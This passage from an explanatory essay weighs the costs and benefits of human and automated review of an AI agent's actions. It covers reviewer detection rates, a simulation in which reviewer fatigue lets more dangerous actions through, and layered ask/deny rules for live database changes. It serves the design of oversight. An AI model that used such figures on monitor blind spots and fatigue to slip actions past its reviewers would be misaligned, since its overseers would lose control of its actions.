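The cost c should also account for good calls that the reviewer blocks. If it blocks 10% of proper refunds and the manager spends two minutes releasing each one, that adds about 10 cents per call. A reviewer with d = 0.89 would still be worthwhile, but one with d = 0.07 would lose money even if running it were free.

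The formula treats d as fixed, although Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands as they saw more prompts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. In the simulation, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked about 64% of actions, and 57% got through when it asked about every action. This result follows from the assumed decline in attention, which the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test makes more plausible. An unnecessary prompt about a 50-dollar refund may therefore also make the manager less alert when a more serious request arrives.

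Review is easier to justify when the possible loss is large. Suppose a change to the live order database has a 0.1% chance of causing 100,000 dollars of damage, an expected loss of 100 dollars. Even a reviewer with d = 0.136 reduces the expected loss by 13.60 dollars, for 17 cents' worth of attention. That review is worth its cost, but it leaves 86.40 dollars of expected loss, compared with 11 dollars if d = 0.89.

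Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its own figures on human reviewers. Its engineers likewise write that auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems. This advice is consistent with the experiment if careful review differs from clicking through prompts. In the database example, an expected loss of 11 dollars remains after auto mode, so a ten-minute examination costing 5 dollars is worthwhile if it catches more than about 45% of what auto mode missed. The testers caught 5% of those commands at a glance. None of these studies measured how much an engineer would catch in ten minutes with the full plan, a tested backup and no other prompts waiting.

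A team can use both human and automated review. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, explicit "ask" and "deny" rules apply before the automated reviewer. The shop could require a person to decide on any command that changes the live database, block commands it never wants, and leave the rest to the automated reviewer.
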